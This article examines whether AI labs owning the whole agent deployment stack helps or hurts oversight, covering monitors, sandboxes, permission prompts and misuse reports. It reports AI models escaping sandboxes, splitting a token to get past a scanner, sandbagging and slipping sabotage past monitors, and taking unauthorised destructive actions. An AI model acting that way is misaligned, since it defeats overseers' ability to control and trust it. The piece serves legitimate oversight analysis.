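# Does a Lab Owning the Full Deployment Stack Help or Hurt Agent Oversight?

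## What is a deployment stack, and how much of it do AI labs own?

An AI agent is an AI model equipped with tools that let it do things such as run code, browse the web or send messages. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent takes a step toward a goal, reads the result and continues until it finishes or somebody stops it. In 2026, several AI labs, the companies that train these models, were selling agents that work in the background without direction at every step. These agents could access a customer's email, calendar and files, and most recently their money.

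A deployment stack is the set of systems between a trained model and its effects. A model by itself only produces output, mostly text, and other systems turn that output into actions such as buying a plane ticket or deleting a file. The first layer is the model service, the servers that run the model. Around it is the harness, the software that gives the model context, runs its tool calls (requests to use a tool, such as a flight search) and applies permission rules. The other layers are the tools themselves, the browser or operating system, the user's device, the cloud computers where much of the work takes place and, if the agent buys something, a payment system.

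Many businesses build their own harness and rent only the model through an API, the interface that lets outside developers send requests to a lab's model from their own software. One agent task may take many requests. A session is all the steps of a task, linked together so that someone can judge them as a whole.

Oversight here means the ability to see what an agent does, limit what it may do, and stop it. A company can have one of these abilities without the others. OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents inside ChatGPT launched on September 29, 2026, have a feature for each. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that every dot works from its own cloud computer, which the owner can open at any time to watch. Actions that could touch the owner's accounts or share information must first pass a check that OpenAI calls auto-review, and a monitoring system can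 pause or stop a dot over a safety concern.

OpenAI supplies all of these features itself, so it is an integrated lab, meaning a developer that owns several adjacent layers of the stack as well as the model. Labs can be integrated to different degrees. An outside checkpoint, by contrast, is a party that the lab does not own and that can inspect, refuse or cut off the lab's agents.

### One trip booking, layer by layer

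Suppose a user in Chicago asks a dot to book a flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel. The request goes to the model service with any context the harness has gathered about the user's plans, and the model returns a proposed step, perhaps a search for flights on certain dates. OpenAI can read both the request and the output, and it can refuse the request by training the model to decline such requests or by using a filter around the model to block the exchange. At this point, no airline, bank or phone maker has seen any of this. If another company had built the agent on OpenAI's API, that company would see the exchange too, and OpenAI would see only what the company sent.

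The harness then carries out the step. Searching for flights is harmless, but emailing the user's passport number to the hotel would share information, so auto-review would have to clear it. When a dot has no assigned task and is looking for ways to help, its connections to the owner's apps are read-only, Riley notes. If the user is an employee, the employer may also be able to see activity at this layer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026) describe conversation logs that organizations can obtain through a compliance platform, including logs of chats that an employee has locked. Microsoft is also working with OpenAI to let customers manage job-specific agents through Agent 365, Microsoft's governance and security product. OpenAI has published the framework behind Codex (its coding agent), ChatGPT Work and dots, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account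 of the September launch event. Outsiders can therefore study the harness code, but they have no say over the copy that OpenAI runs.

The dot needs a tool to reach a travel company. OpenAI's plugins connect dots to more than 4,000 apps, and OpenAI decides which plugins to list. The travel company chooses which functions to offer through the plugin and can refuse any request. The connection may also rely on a standard from a rival lab. The Decoder's *Developers can now build and deploy both apps and agents* explains that OpenAI's kit for app developers builds on the Model Context Protocol, which came from Anthropic. The protocol specifies how messages travel, but doesn't by itself let Anthropic see a booking.

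If the hotel has no plugin, the dot can open the hotel's website in a browser. OpenAI controls the environment when the browser runs on the dot's cloud computer. With permission, a dot can also work directly on the owner's laptop, where the maker of the operating system sets the outer limits on what it can do. Phones are more restrictive. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer*, points out that OpenAI has to work within Google's and Apple's rules on phones, where the platform owner governs system permissions, background processes and the flow of data from cameras and microphones. Apple is now building a formal way to grant such access. Through App Intents, a developer declares which actions an app supports so that Siri can use them. Quintet (2026), in *Apple Is Considering an App Store for iPhone AI Agents*, reports that developers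 can already test these integrations and that App Store submissions open in the spring.

The website can also refuse an agent. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents from their platforms.

The device matters most when the user approves an action. Before a dot can pay for the flight, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. On an iPhone, the purchase therefore depends on a check by Apple's hardware. Texts between the user and a dot involve another company, the outside messaging provider Linq, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

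The work continues on the cloud computer even when the user's laptop is closed. Whoever operates that computer can inspect its files and traffic and switch it off. OpenAI operates the computer for a dot, and the owner can look in. The arrangement is different when a lab's agents run on another company's infrastructure. In September, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division launched Bedrock Managed Agents, which brings a second large company into this layer.

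Payment is the layer that involves the most outside companies. OpenAI built its wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that agents pay without access to the user's actual card details. They use a payment token instead. Under the integration that Visa and OpenAI announced in June, users would decide how much an agent may spend, with which merchants, and when it must ask first, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Visa monitors for fraud and handles disputed charges and refunds. A card network can therefore decline the Lisbon booking without knowing why the agent chose it. At the time of the announcement, it was still unsettled who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. There may also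 be less human approval over time, since OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the purchase.

The number of outside checkpoints depends on the route. A booking made with a plugin, a cloud computer and the wallet goes through the travel company and the card network, and it involves Apple or Google only when the user approves it on a phone. The same booking made on the user's own laptop also runs inside an operating system that OpenAI does not control. Without selling any devices, OpenAI has already moved much of an agent's work beyond the control of operating system vendors.

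### Who owns what in late 2026

The table below covers the layers around the model, but not the model itself, and draws partly on two further sources. Axios' *OpenAI's push to make ChatGPT the new OS* (2025) reports that Google, Microsoft and Apple make the operating systems on the vast majority of phones and computers. Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026), a hands-on review of OpenAI's September products, names the rival agents already in use.

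| Company | Agent or harness | Tool or app directory | Browser or operating system | Device | Agent's cloud computer | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dots, per Riley | Plugin directory, per Shipper | In-app browser, per Shipper | Phone reported, unconfirmed, per Keverenge | One for each dot, per Riley | ChatGPT Wallet, on the card networks, per OpenAI |
| Google | | Google Play, per OpenAI | Android, per Keverenge | Pixel phones, per Keverenge | | Universal Cart, per The Next Web |
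| Anthropic | | Model Context Protocol (a standard, not a directory), per The Decoder | | | | |
| Microsoft | Agent 365 (management controls), per Riley | | Windows, per Axios | | | |
| Apple | Siri; own autonomous agent reported for late 2027 at the earliest, per Quintet | App Store, per Quintet | iOS, per Axios | iPhone, per Quintet | | App Store billing, per OpenAI |
| Meta | Muse, per Riley | | Missed out on mobile, per Axios | | Dedicated computer for Muse, per Riley | |
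| xAI | Grok Bots, per Shipper | | | | | |

A blank cell means unknown, not "no". Google and Microsoft both run large cloud businesses, but the cloud column doesn't show where a given agent does its work.

Even with the gaps, the companies clearly start from different ends of the stack. Apple and Google control the device, the operating system and the app store, and are adding agents on top. OpenAI and Meta control popular agents and the cloud computers those agents run on, but depend on other companies for users' phones.

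### OpenAI's move from chatbot to platform

OpenAI has tried to become a platform for other companies' software since 2023, when it launched custom versions of ChatGPT and a store to list them. Interest faded, and the store became largely a way for companies to build internal tools. OpenAI tried again in October 2025, with apps from Spotify, Zillow, Figma, Canva and Booking.com that ran inside the chat window. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Axios at the time that users might come to see ChatGPT as "a type of operating system", though he conceded that it was not literally one.

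On December 17, 2025, OpenAI opened a directory of these apps to users and invited all developers to build more. Small (2025) noted in *OpenAI Just Opened a App Store for ChatGPT* that the company had not worked out how to make money from it. By the end of March 2026 there were more than 300 integrations, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) called the start sluggish, based on interviews with app makers. The apps were hard to find, and hesitant partner companies had limited what their own apps could do. Airbnb had stayed out. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said he had told OpenAI's Sam Altman that an app store like the iPhone's needed a full developer kit and an operating system.

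These complaints matter for oversight because a travel company that withholds its booking function from ChatGPT acts as an outside checkpoint, whether its motive is safety, commerce or caution. In early 2026, this was enough to restrict what the platform could do.

OpenAI addressed several of the complaints at its September 2026 event. Plugins can now include interactive panels, file viewers and editors, so developers can build whole applications inside ChatGPT. ChatGPT lists plugins in a directory and recommends them during conversations. Users can sign in to other companies' products with a ChatGPT account and, in a limited preview, spend their ChatGPT usage allowance there. A marketplace lets large customers put part of their committed OpenAI spending toward approved partner software. *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) also lists Space,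 a shared workspace for teams and their dots, and a version of Codex that developers can run in the cloud and monitor from a phone. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) presents these changes as opening ChatGPT, with its 1.2 billion weekly users, to developers as a surface that people and agents share.

OpenAI also introduced a review process for plugins, so it can inspect and refuse other companies' software on its platform, as Apple has long done with apps. No equivalent outside reviewer checks OpenAI's own dots inside ChatGPT.

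Labs' control of the stack is still limited. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Agents at the App Store Gates*, argues that OpenAI has built most of an app store but lacks a payment system, since it announced no billing or revenue sharing for developers, and that Apple and Google still control the operating systems. Customers who subscribe to ChatGPT in its iPhone or Android app still go through Apple's or Google's store. The technology also doesn't always work. Shipper's dot warned him that a new flight time would clash with a meeting request he had not read, but he found dots too buggy to recommend at launch, with frequent permission problems. Chesky has tried to book Airbnb stays through Meta's Muse and another agent, Instinct, and was no more impressed.

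### The speaker, the phone and Apple's possible agent store

OpenAI itself has said little about its hardware. In July 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said a "family of devices" was "coming soon", but he did not say what form the devices would take or give a date (Gangwar, 2026, *Not just one*). Altman told an interviewer in September that the hardware was worth waiting for.

The rest comes from press reports. In July, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the project who described a movable speaker without a screen. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, relays that it may use cameras, sensors and personal data, and that OpenAI plans to unveil it in 2026 and sell it in 2027. An August report, covered in TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026), added that the speaker is shaped like a doughnut,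 has moving parts and would cost more than $300.

The phone is less certain. Chinese newspapers reported in November that a subsidiary of Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, had won an order to build it, and that it might reach the market in late 2027 or 2028. Neither OpenAI nor Foxconn has confirmed this. *OpenAI's Reported AI Phone* (Ofonagoro, 2026) says the device could center on agents that carry out tasks across services, instead of separate apps. A lawsuit in which Apple accuses OpenAI of obtaining trade secrets through former Apple employees could delay the hardware.

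For oversight, the most important unknown is the phone's operating system. Parekh wrote in October that OpenAI was working on its own, but Keverenge later treated the question as open and considered a customized Android the natural starting point. If OpenAI used Android, it would still be building on Google's software, though Google's ability to check the agent would depend on the terms on which OpenAI used it. If OpenAI used its own system, it would set its agent's permissions itself, and no large outside party would remain on the device.

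Apple may be moving in the opposite direction, toward hosting other companies' agents. On December 6, 2026, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported that Apple had internally discussed an App Store for AI agents. According to Quintet, one idea is to let developers bundle an agent with their app, as some already do with iMessage extensions. Apple has announced nothing, and the report doesn't specify a date, what such an agent could do, or what access it would need. Apple has a commercial reason to be interested. Gurman estimates that it earns more than $20 billion a year from the App Store and about as much from its search deal with Google, and both could suffer if people ask an assistant to do what they now do through apps and searches. If Apple went ahead and reviewed agents as it reviews apps, labs that wanted to reach iPhone owners this way would have to pass an outside review designed for agents.

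### The case for one owner and the case against

Supporters of integration can argue that a company that owns the whole stack is best placed to oversee an agent. An agent may do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent, such as a calendar lookup, a copied file, a message and a payment. A company that runs the model, harness, browser, cloud computer and wallet can link these steps into one session and judge them together. Separate owners would each see only some of the steps and might have no lawful way to pool what they know. The integrated company can also place each limit at the layer where the agent is least able to get around it. In an emergency, it can halt the model, freeze the computer and cancel the payment token without anyone else's consent. It is also clearly responsible for any harm, which gives it a strong incentive to oversee the agent well.

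The argument against a lab owning the full stack is that the lab itself may be wrong. If it has overlooked a flaw in its model, or persuaded itself that a risky product is ready, it will apply the same judgment in every layer it owns. It may have checks in the harness, the directory and the cloud, but the people who wrote them share the same assumptions and the same pressure to ship, so an action that gets past one check will probably get past the rest. An operating system vendor, a bank or a customer's security team has different engineers, different information and its own reasons to refuse. Each time a lab takes over another layer, it removes one of these parties, which are the only ones in the stack that can refuse the lab as well as the agent.

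## What can a lab see when it owns the product an agent runs in?

The argument for a single owner begins with visibility, since a company can judge an agent's steps together only if it knows which steps belong together. Anthropic is well placed to compare owning the product with supplying only the model. Outside developers build agents on its Claude models through an API, while programmers use Claude Code, a coding agent for which Anthropic also supplies the harness. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines both kinds of traffic with the same privacy-preserving software. What the researchers could learn depended heavily on whether the traffic came from the API or Claude Code.

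### One lab, two views

The researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API. Claude read each call with context that included the developer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point, then rated the call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. It also judged whether a human seemed to be involved. The researchers also took about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, which they could follow from the first request to the last.

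Anthropic used the sessions to measure how long Claude works alone. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The researchers could also see how people's behavior changed with experience. New users let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

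In the API sample, about 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in 73%, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. These figures describe the average action well, but they don't show how long an agent had been running, what it did next, or whether its user was a novice. Anthropic had "no reliable way" to join separate API requests into sessions. It also often could not tell whether an action was real. An agent that ordered cryptocurrency trades might have been spending money or taking part in a simulation, and Anthropic believes that many apparent data thefts were security evaluations.

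The numbers are uncertain for several reasons. Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking them against the underlying data. When they validated the method by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper bounds. However, a customer might review an agent's work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it. The software also dropped any cluster of activity that came from too few calls or customers. This protects privacy but makes the study a poor guide to rare misuse, because a task that only one dangerous customer attempted would not appear.

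The comparison isn't a controlled experiment either. Claude Code users overwhelmingly write software, while the API serves thousands of businesses with different needs, so some of the difference between the two sets of results must come from the users. But Anthropic's inability to link API requests comes from the kind of access it has, and would remain even if every API customer were a programmer.

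Owning the harness also lets a lab check transcripts against telemetry, the data that the product records automatically. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic had a model read the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and label each by type of work. Telemetry showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code. But Anthropic could not see what happened after a session ended, such as whether anyone used the code. The analysis also excluded non-interactive use, a substantial share of the activity, in which no person is there to notice a mistake.

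### Why linking changes the odds

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a lab loses when it sees calls one at a time. Suppose that the odds that a given session is an attempt at misuse are 1 to 10,000. No single call in such a session is damning. One lists the machines on a network, another opens a configuration file, and an ordinary administrator might do either. But each call is slightly more typical of misuse than of honest work. Statisticians express the strength of such evidence as a log-likelihood ratio, which is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the call is under misuse than under normal use. If the ratio is 0.2, each call is about 1.22 times likelier under misuse, and the odds after *n* linked calls are:

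odds = (1 / 10,000) × e^(0.2 × *n*)

After one call, the odds of misuse are still only about 1 to 8,200, so a lab that banned customers on this evidence would ban about 8,200 innocent ones for every guilty one. After thirty linked calls the odds are about 1 to 25, and they pass even odds at the forty-seventh call. After sixty, the evidence has multiplied the starting odds by e^12, or about 163,000, which brings them to about 16 to 1 in favor of misuse, even though the sixtieth call was no more suspicious than the first. Linking calls can also clear people, because the calls in an ordinary session will on average lower the odds of misuse.

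The calculation assumes that the calls are independent pieces of evidence, given whether the session is misuse, but real calls often aren't independent. A security firm that scans one of its own servers will probably scan the next fifty, and the fiftieth scan adds almost nothing to what the first one showed. In the extreme case where all sixty calls repeat the same evidence, the odds stay at 1 to 8,200. Even if the correlation between every pair of calls is only 0.1, and the suspicion scores follow a normal distribution, sixty calls provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and the odds reach only about 1 to 1,800. A lab that multiplied as if the calls were independent would think it had a strong case and would mostly be accusing innocent people. A monitor therefore has to read the sequence and work out which steps add new evidence, rather than just keep a running total.

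API calls are also less isolated in practice than in the example. A harness usually sends the earlier conversation with each new request, and Claude read that history when it classified the calls in Anthropic's sample. The last call in a long conversation can therefore contain much of the evidence from the previous fifty-nine. The lab loses the most context when the harness trims the history, opens a new conversation or divides the work among several agents. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers that Anthropic investigated in 2026 had a lead agent split its reconnaissance among many subagents running in parallel, so each subagent's conversation would contain only its own part of the job.

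### Linking without owning the harness

OpenAI has since closed part of this gap for outside developers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that checks tool use for signs that the model is acting outside the user's instructions, such as moving sensitive data without authorization. The monitor covers ChatGPT and Codex, which OpenAI owns, and the Responses API, which other companies use to build agents.

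How much the monitor can do for those companies depends on how they send their requests. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor can recognize that one request continues another if the developer uses any of three features: reasoning that persists between requests, a connection that stays open (a WebSocket), or OpenAI's own method of compacting long conversations. Without them, the monitor still reads each request and can send an alert, but it can't assemble the requests into a session or stop the conversation automatically. The monitor doesn't cover Chat Completions, an older interface, because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

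This weakens the argument for owning the product. To link requests, a lab needs a record of which ones belong together, and OpenAI can keep that record even when another company supplies the harness. Owning the product still lets the lab decide for every user whether to use the features that make linking possible. Outside developers make that choice themselves, and anyone planning misuse has a reason not to use them.

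### Where the evidence of misuse comes from

Labs' misuse reports don't clearly show that owning the product is decisive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russian espionage operation, data thefts by suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, and the campaign by the Chinese-speaking group that used subagents. The report gives details of these cases but doesn't identify the signal that first exposed the attackers, so readers can't tell whether it came from a session-level view of Claude Code, a filter on the model or a tip from outside.

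Outside tips matter. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. The last two are outside Anthropic's stack. Anthropic also credits a mix of automated safeguards and human investigators with finding 832 accounts it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026.

The Russian case shows how much a lab can reconstruct once it knows where to look. The attackers ran much of their operation through Claude Code skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for the agent. They used AI to build phishing sites, sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and rewrite their malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic could describe this workflow and identified more than 20 targeted organizations. But Microsoft's threat researchers had already documented one part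 of the campaign in July 2026, without running the agent that helped carry it out. The attackers had compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used the networks to deliver malware to guests, a method Microsoft named CaptiveCrunch.

Stolen credentials are a harder problem for any lab that relies on account records, because an API key identifies the customer who pays for a request, not the person who sends it. ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. In a month-long campaign, a French-speaking hacktivist rotated requests among many stolen keys, so that the malicious traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. Linking requests by account in such a case splits one attacker's work among several victims and mixes it with the victims' own requests.

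### How OpenAI watches its own agents

A lab sees the most when it is also the customer, because it then supplies the model and the harness, owns the computers, employs the users and knows what the agent was supposed to do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what the company found when it gave a limited number of employees a model designed to work autonomously for very long periods.

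In one internal OpenAI test, the model worked on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the challenge's rules ask for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those. Its sandbox was designed to block outside access, so it spent about an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and posted the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records cite it. Those contestants saw a good entry, and only OpenAI could know that the model had broken an instruction and escaped from a sandbox to post it.

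In another incident, closer to the arithmetic above, the model was trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the computers that scored a test. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the whole string never reached the scanner. Each action could pass a check on its own. The clearest evidence came from the model layer, where the model had written in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

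OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The company reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior and that everything they missed was low severity. It gives no percentages, and the replays were not exact because the model didn't always try the same thing again. In one of the misses, a model tried and failed to get into other employees' computing environments, which an outside reviewer might not have rated as low severity.

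By September 2026, OpenAI was monitoring all internal tool use by Astra-based models, using a system that alerts staff who can stop the work. The external monitor is based on this internal one, so customers benefit from what OpenAI learned about its own agents. Internal traffic also lets the company compare models before release. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop could mean that Astra behaves better, though it could also be partly because Astra reveals less.

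### Reasoning text and activations

That second possibility is a concern because much of the monitoring relies on reasoning text, also called chain of thought, which a model writes out before it answers or acts. Customers rarely get all of it. The *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, an outside catalog of agents and their safety features, reports that users see a summarized version. OpenAI says its internal testers had access to reasoning text that is not available through external interfaces. A company that builds on a lab's API may therefore know every step its agent took, while only the lab has the full reasoning text behind those steps.

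The lab can also measure activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. OpenAI uses small classifiers to detect activation patterns that tend to precede harmful content. When a classifier detects one, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check to determine whether to block it. These classifiers must be trained on the activations of the model they monitor, so a bank or an operating system vendor that sees only the agent's actions can't build them.

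A lab that runs its own model service can also read the reasoning and activations behind an API customer's request, so neither depends on owning the product. A lab that owns the product can also see the rest of the session, what the user approved or interrupted, and a record of what the harness actually did. Supporters of integration sometimes count all of this access as a benefit of the full stack, including the reasoning and activations the lab could read anyway.

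Reasoning text is also becoming less informative. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on evaluations on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to hide, and it found no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking reasoning. OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak was still "deeply worried" by the trend, according to the AI news publication Transformer. He said that OpenAI's strategy currently has no good substitute for this kind of monitoring.

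A lab can damage this evidence itself by grading reasoning text during training, because the model may learn to write reasoning that earns good grades whether or not it reflects what the model is going to do. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Customers who see only a summary of the reasoning would be unlikely to discover such a mistake on their own.

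### Account history

Some misuse takes place over weeks, so even a complete record of one session may not reveal it. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. In its own products, a lab knows which account started each session and can look back at that account's earlier sessions. One OpenAI safeguard pools safety signals from separate conversations, and accounts that collect enough warnings can face closer review, tighter limits or a ban.

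An API account usually belongs to a business, which may have thousands of users of its own. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an optional safety identifier to their traffic so that OpenAI can trace behavior to one person and act against that person alone. Without the identifier, OpenAI can see that someone using the account is misbehaving but may have to restrict all of the business's users or none of them. Anthropic had a milder form of this problem in its autonomy study. It could show how Claude Code users changed over hundreds of sessions, but it could not measure how experienced its API users were.

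### What the visibility costs, and where it ends

A full record of an agent's work reveals a lot about the person it works for. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, mostly coding, a classifier inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of cases from clues such as file names, vocabulary, legal filings and clinical data. An always-on assistant with access to its owner's email, calendar and bank card would leave a much more personal record, and thieves, courts and governments would have more reason to try to get it from the company that holds it.

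Labs have responded by limiting what they keep or read, which reduces what they can oversee. Some OpenAI customers have a zero data retention agreement. In March 2026, OpenAI manually reviewed suspicious accounts only on products without such an agreement and relied on automated filters for the rest. The Astra monitor is subject to the same agreements, so OpenAI can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. Anthropic describes linking API requests while preserving privacy as a problem for the whole industry to work on. A lab might get most of the safety benefit by linking requests under a temporary identifier and keeping only the sessions that a monitor flags. But if it later discovered a kind of misuse that the monitor couldn't detect, it would have no unflagged sessions to search for earlier cases.

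A lab may also see a problem too late to prevent it. OpenAI's external monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance. OpenAI's guide to handling the monitor's alerts, also titled *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the request does not undo it. If an agent has already emailed a customer list to a stranger, for example, the lab will have a record of the leak but won't have prevented it.

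A lab sees only the traffic of its own models, however many layers of the stack it owns. Attackers already use models from more than one provider. The French-speaking hacktivist had agents review findings from different AI models. Another criminal group tricked an AI vendor's testing system into handing over its keys from several labs, then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. If such a group plans an attack with one lab's model and carries it out with another's, each lab may see only half of the attack, which looks harmless by itself. The victim's security team, or a cloud company that hosts several of the targets, might be the first to connect the two halves.

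## Who enforces the limits on what an agent may do?

Preventing a leak, rather than recording it, requires a limit already in place. A lab that owns more of the stack can set more of these limits itself, but it also writes more of the code they depend on and decides alone how strict they should be.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes the different ways the company confines three agents in its own products and how well this has worked, including several failures. Google and Microsoft have published comparable designs for Chrome and Windows, where one company owns both an assistant and the layer that confines it.

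### Seven places to put a limit

Suppose an agent on a company laptop must not send the salary file to a stranger. The lab can train the model to refuse, a second model called a classifier can label the attempt dangerous and block it, or the harness can require the user's approval first. These limits are probabilistic, because each depends on a judgment that will sometimes be wrong. A hard boundary applies a fixed rule instead. For example, the operating system can deny the agent access to the salary file, whatever reason the agent gives for requesting it.

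| Place | How it limits the agent | Kind | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model tends to refuse | Probabilistic | The lab |
| Classifier | A second model blocks actions that look dangerous | Probabilistic | The lab or the harness maker |
| Permission prompt | A person approves or refuses | Probabilistic | The harness maker decides when to ask, and the user answers |
| Operating system sandbox | The system refuses access to files and networks outside a policy | Hard | The system's vendor builds it, and the harness maker usually configures it |
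| Virtual machine | The agent's code runs in a simulated computer that holds only selected files | Hard | As above, or a cloud operator |
| Egress control | A filter refuses destinations that are not on a list | Hard | Whoever runs the machine or network |
| Receiving website | The site refuses a login, a function or a payment | Hard, unless the site must first work out that its visitor is an agent | The site's owner |

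A hard boundary can still fail. The software behind it may have a bug, and capable agents sometimes look for one, as OpenAI's model did before it posted its contest entry. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. The boundary may also work as written but leave something dangerous within the agent's reach. The advantage of a hard boundary is that it protects against a threat regardless of the cause. Anthropic points out that a password that never enters the sandbox can't be stolen from there, whether the threat comes from a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

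Probabilistic limits are weaker against anyone who keeps trying. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection, where attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt between them, the success rate was around 5–6%.

The receiving website or database is the only place in the table that a lab doesn't gain control of by building more of the stack. A database that gives an agent read-only access will refuse a deletion no matter whose harness sent it. Anthropic argues that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access far more broadly than one that can write to live systems. A website has more trouble enforcing limits when an agent works in its user's logged-in browser, because a retailer that bans agents, for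 example, may be unable to tell the agent from the user.

### Why people approve almost everything

When Claude Code launched, the agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. This seemed reasonable because most users were developers, who could read a command and judge what it would do. Within weeks, Anthropic saw approval fatigue, in which users paid less attention to each prompt the more prompts they received. Users approved roughly 93% of prompts.

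That figure shows how rarely a prompt changes anything, which makes it hard for users to stay alert for a request they should refuse. It doesn't measure how often they miss one, because most of the requests were probably harmless and a careful user would have approved those too.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites some more direct evidence that people approve things they shouldn't. In an experiment by Yan, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Yan compared approval of each action, automated review by a model, and rules that the participants wrote in advance. The participants' rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a human had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Because the day was simulated, participants had less to lose than someone whose own files were at stake.

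Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants weighed an action's risk, whether it fit the task, and the environment the agent was running in, but how closely they checked requests also depended on trust and time pressure. Many were unsure what their agents did behind the scenes. The researchers recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only mean that the user is tired. Otherwise, a harness that learns from its user's clicks could start automatically allowing actions that the user approved only out of fatigue.

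Anthropic's first remedy was to add a sandbox to Claude Code, so that users no longer had to approve actions the sandbox made safe. Permission prompts fell by 84%, and most of those that remained were about steps that would cross the sandbox's boundary. Anthropic doesn't report whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### Auto mode and its misses

The second remedy, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was to let a model answer the prompts. Actions that can't change anything, such as a file search, go ahead without a check. Edits inside the project folder, which a developer can review and reverse, also go ahead unchecked. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which first gives a quick yes or no under instructions to block when in doubt. If the first answer is to block, the same model reconsiders the action,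 reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final. Claude receives the reason for a refusal and can look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and escalates to a human.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve something, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain injected instructions. Auto mode can therefore stop a model that has learned to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning text, provided that the action itself looks dangerous.

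Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had been overeager, meaning that it had tried to help by doing something the user hadn't authorized. Earlier incidents included deleting branches of a shared code repository and attempting to change a live database. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. The released version adds the second check, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The second check also raised the miss rate on 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

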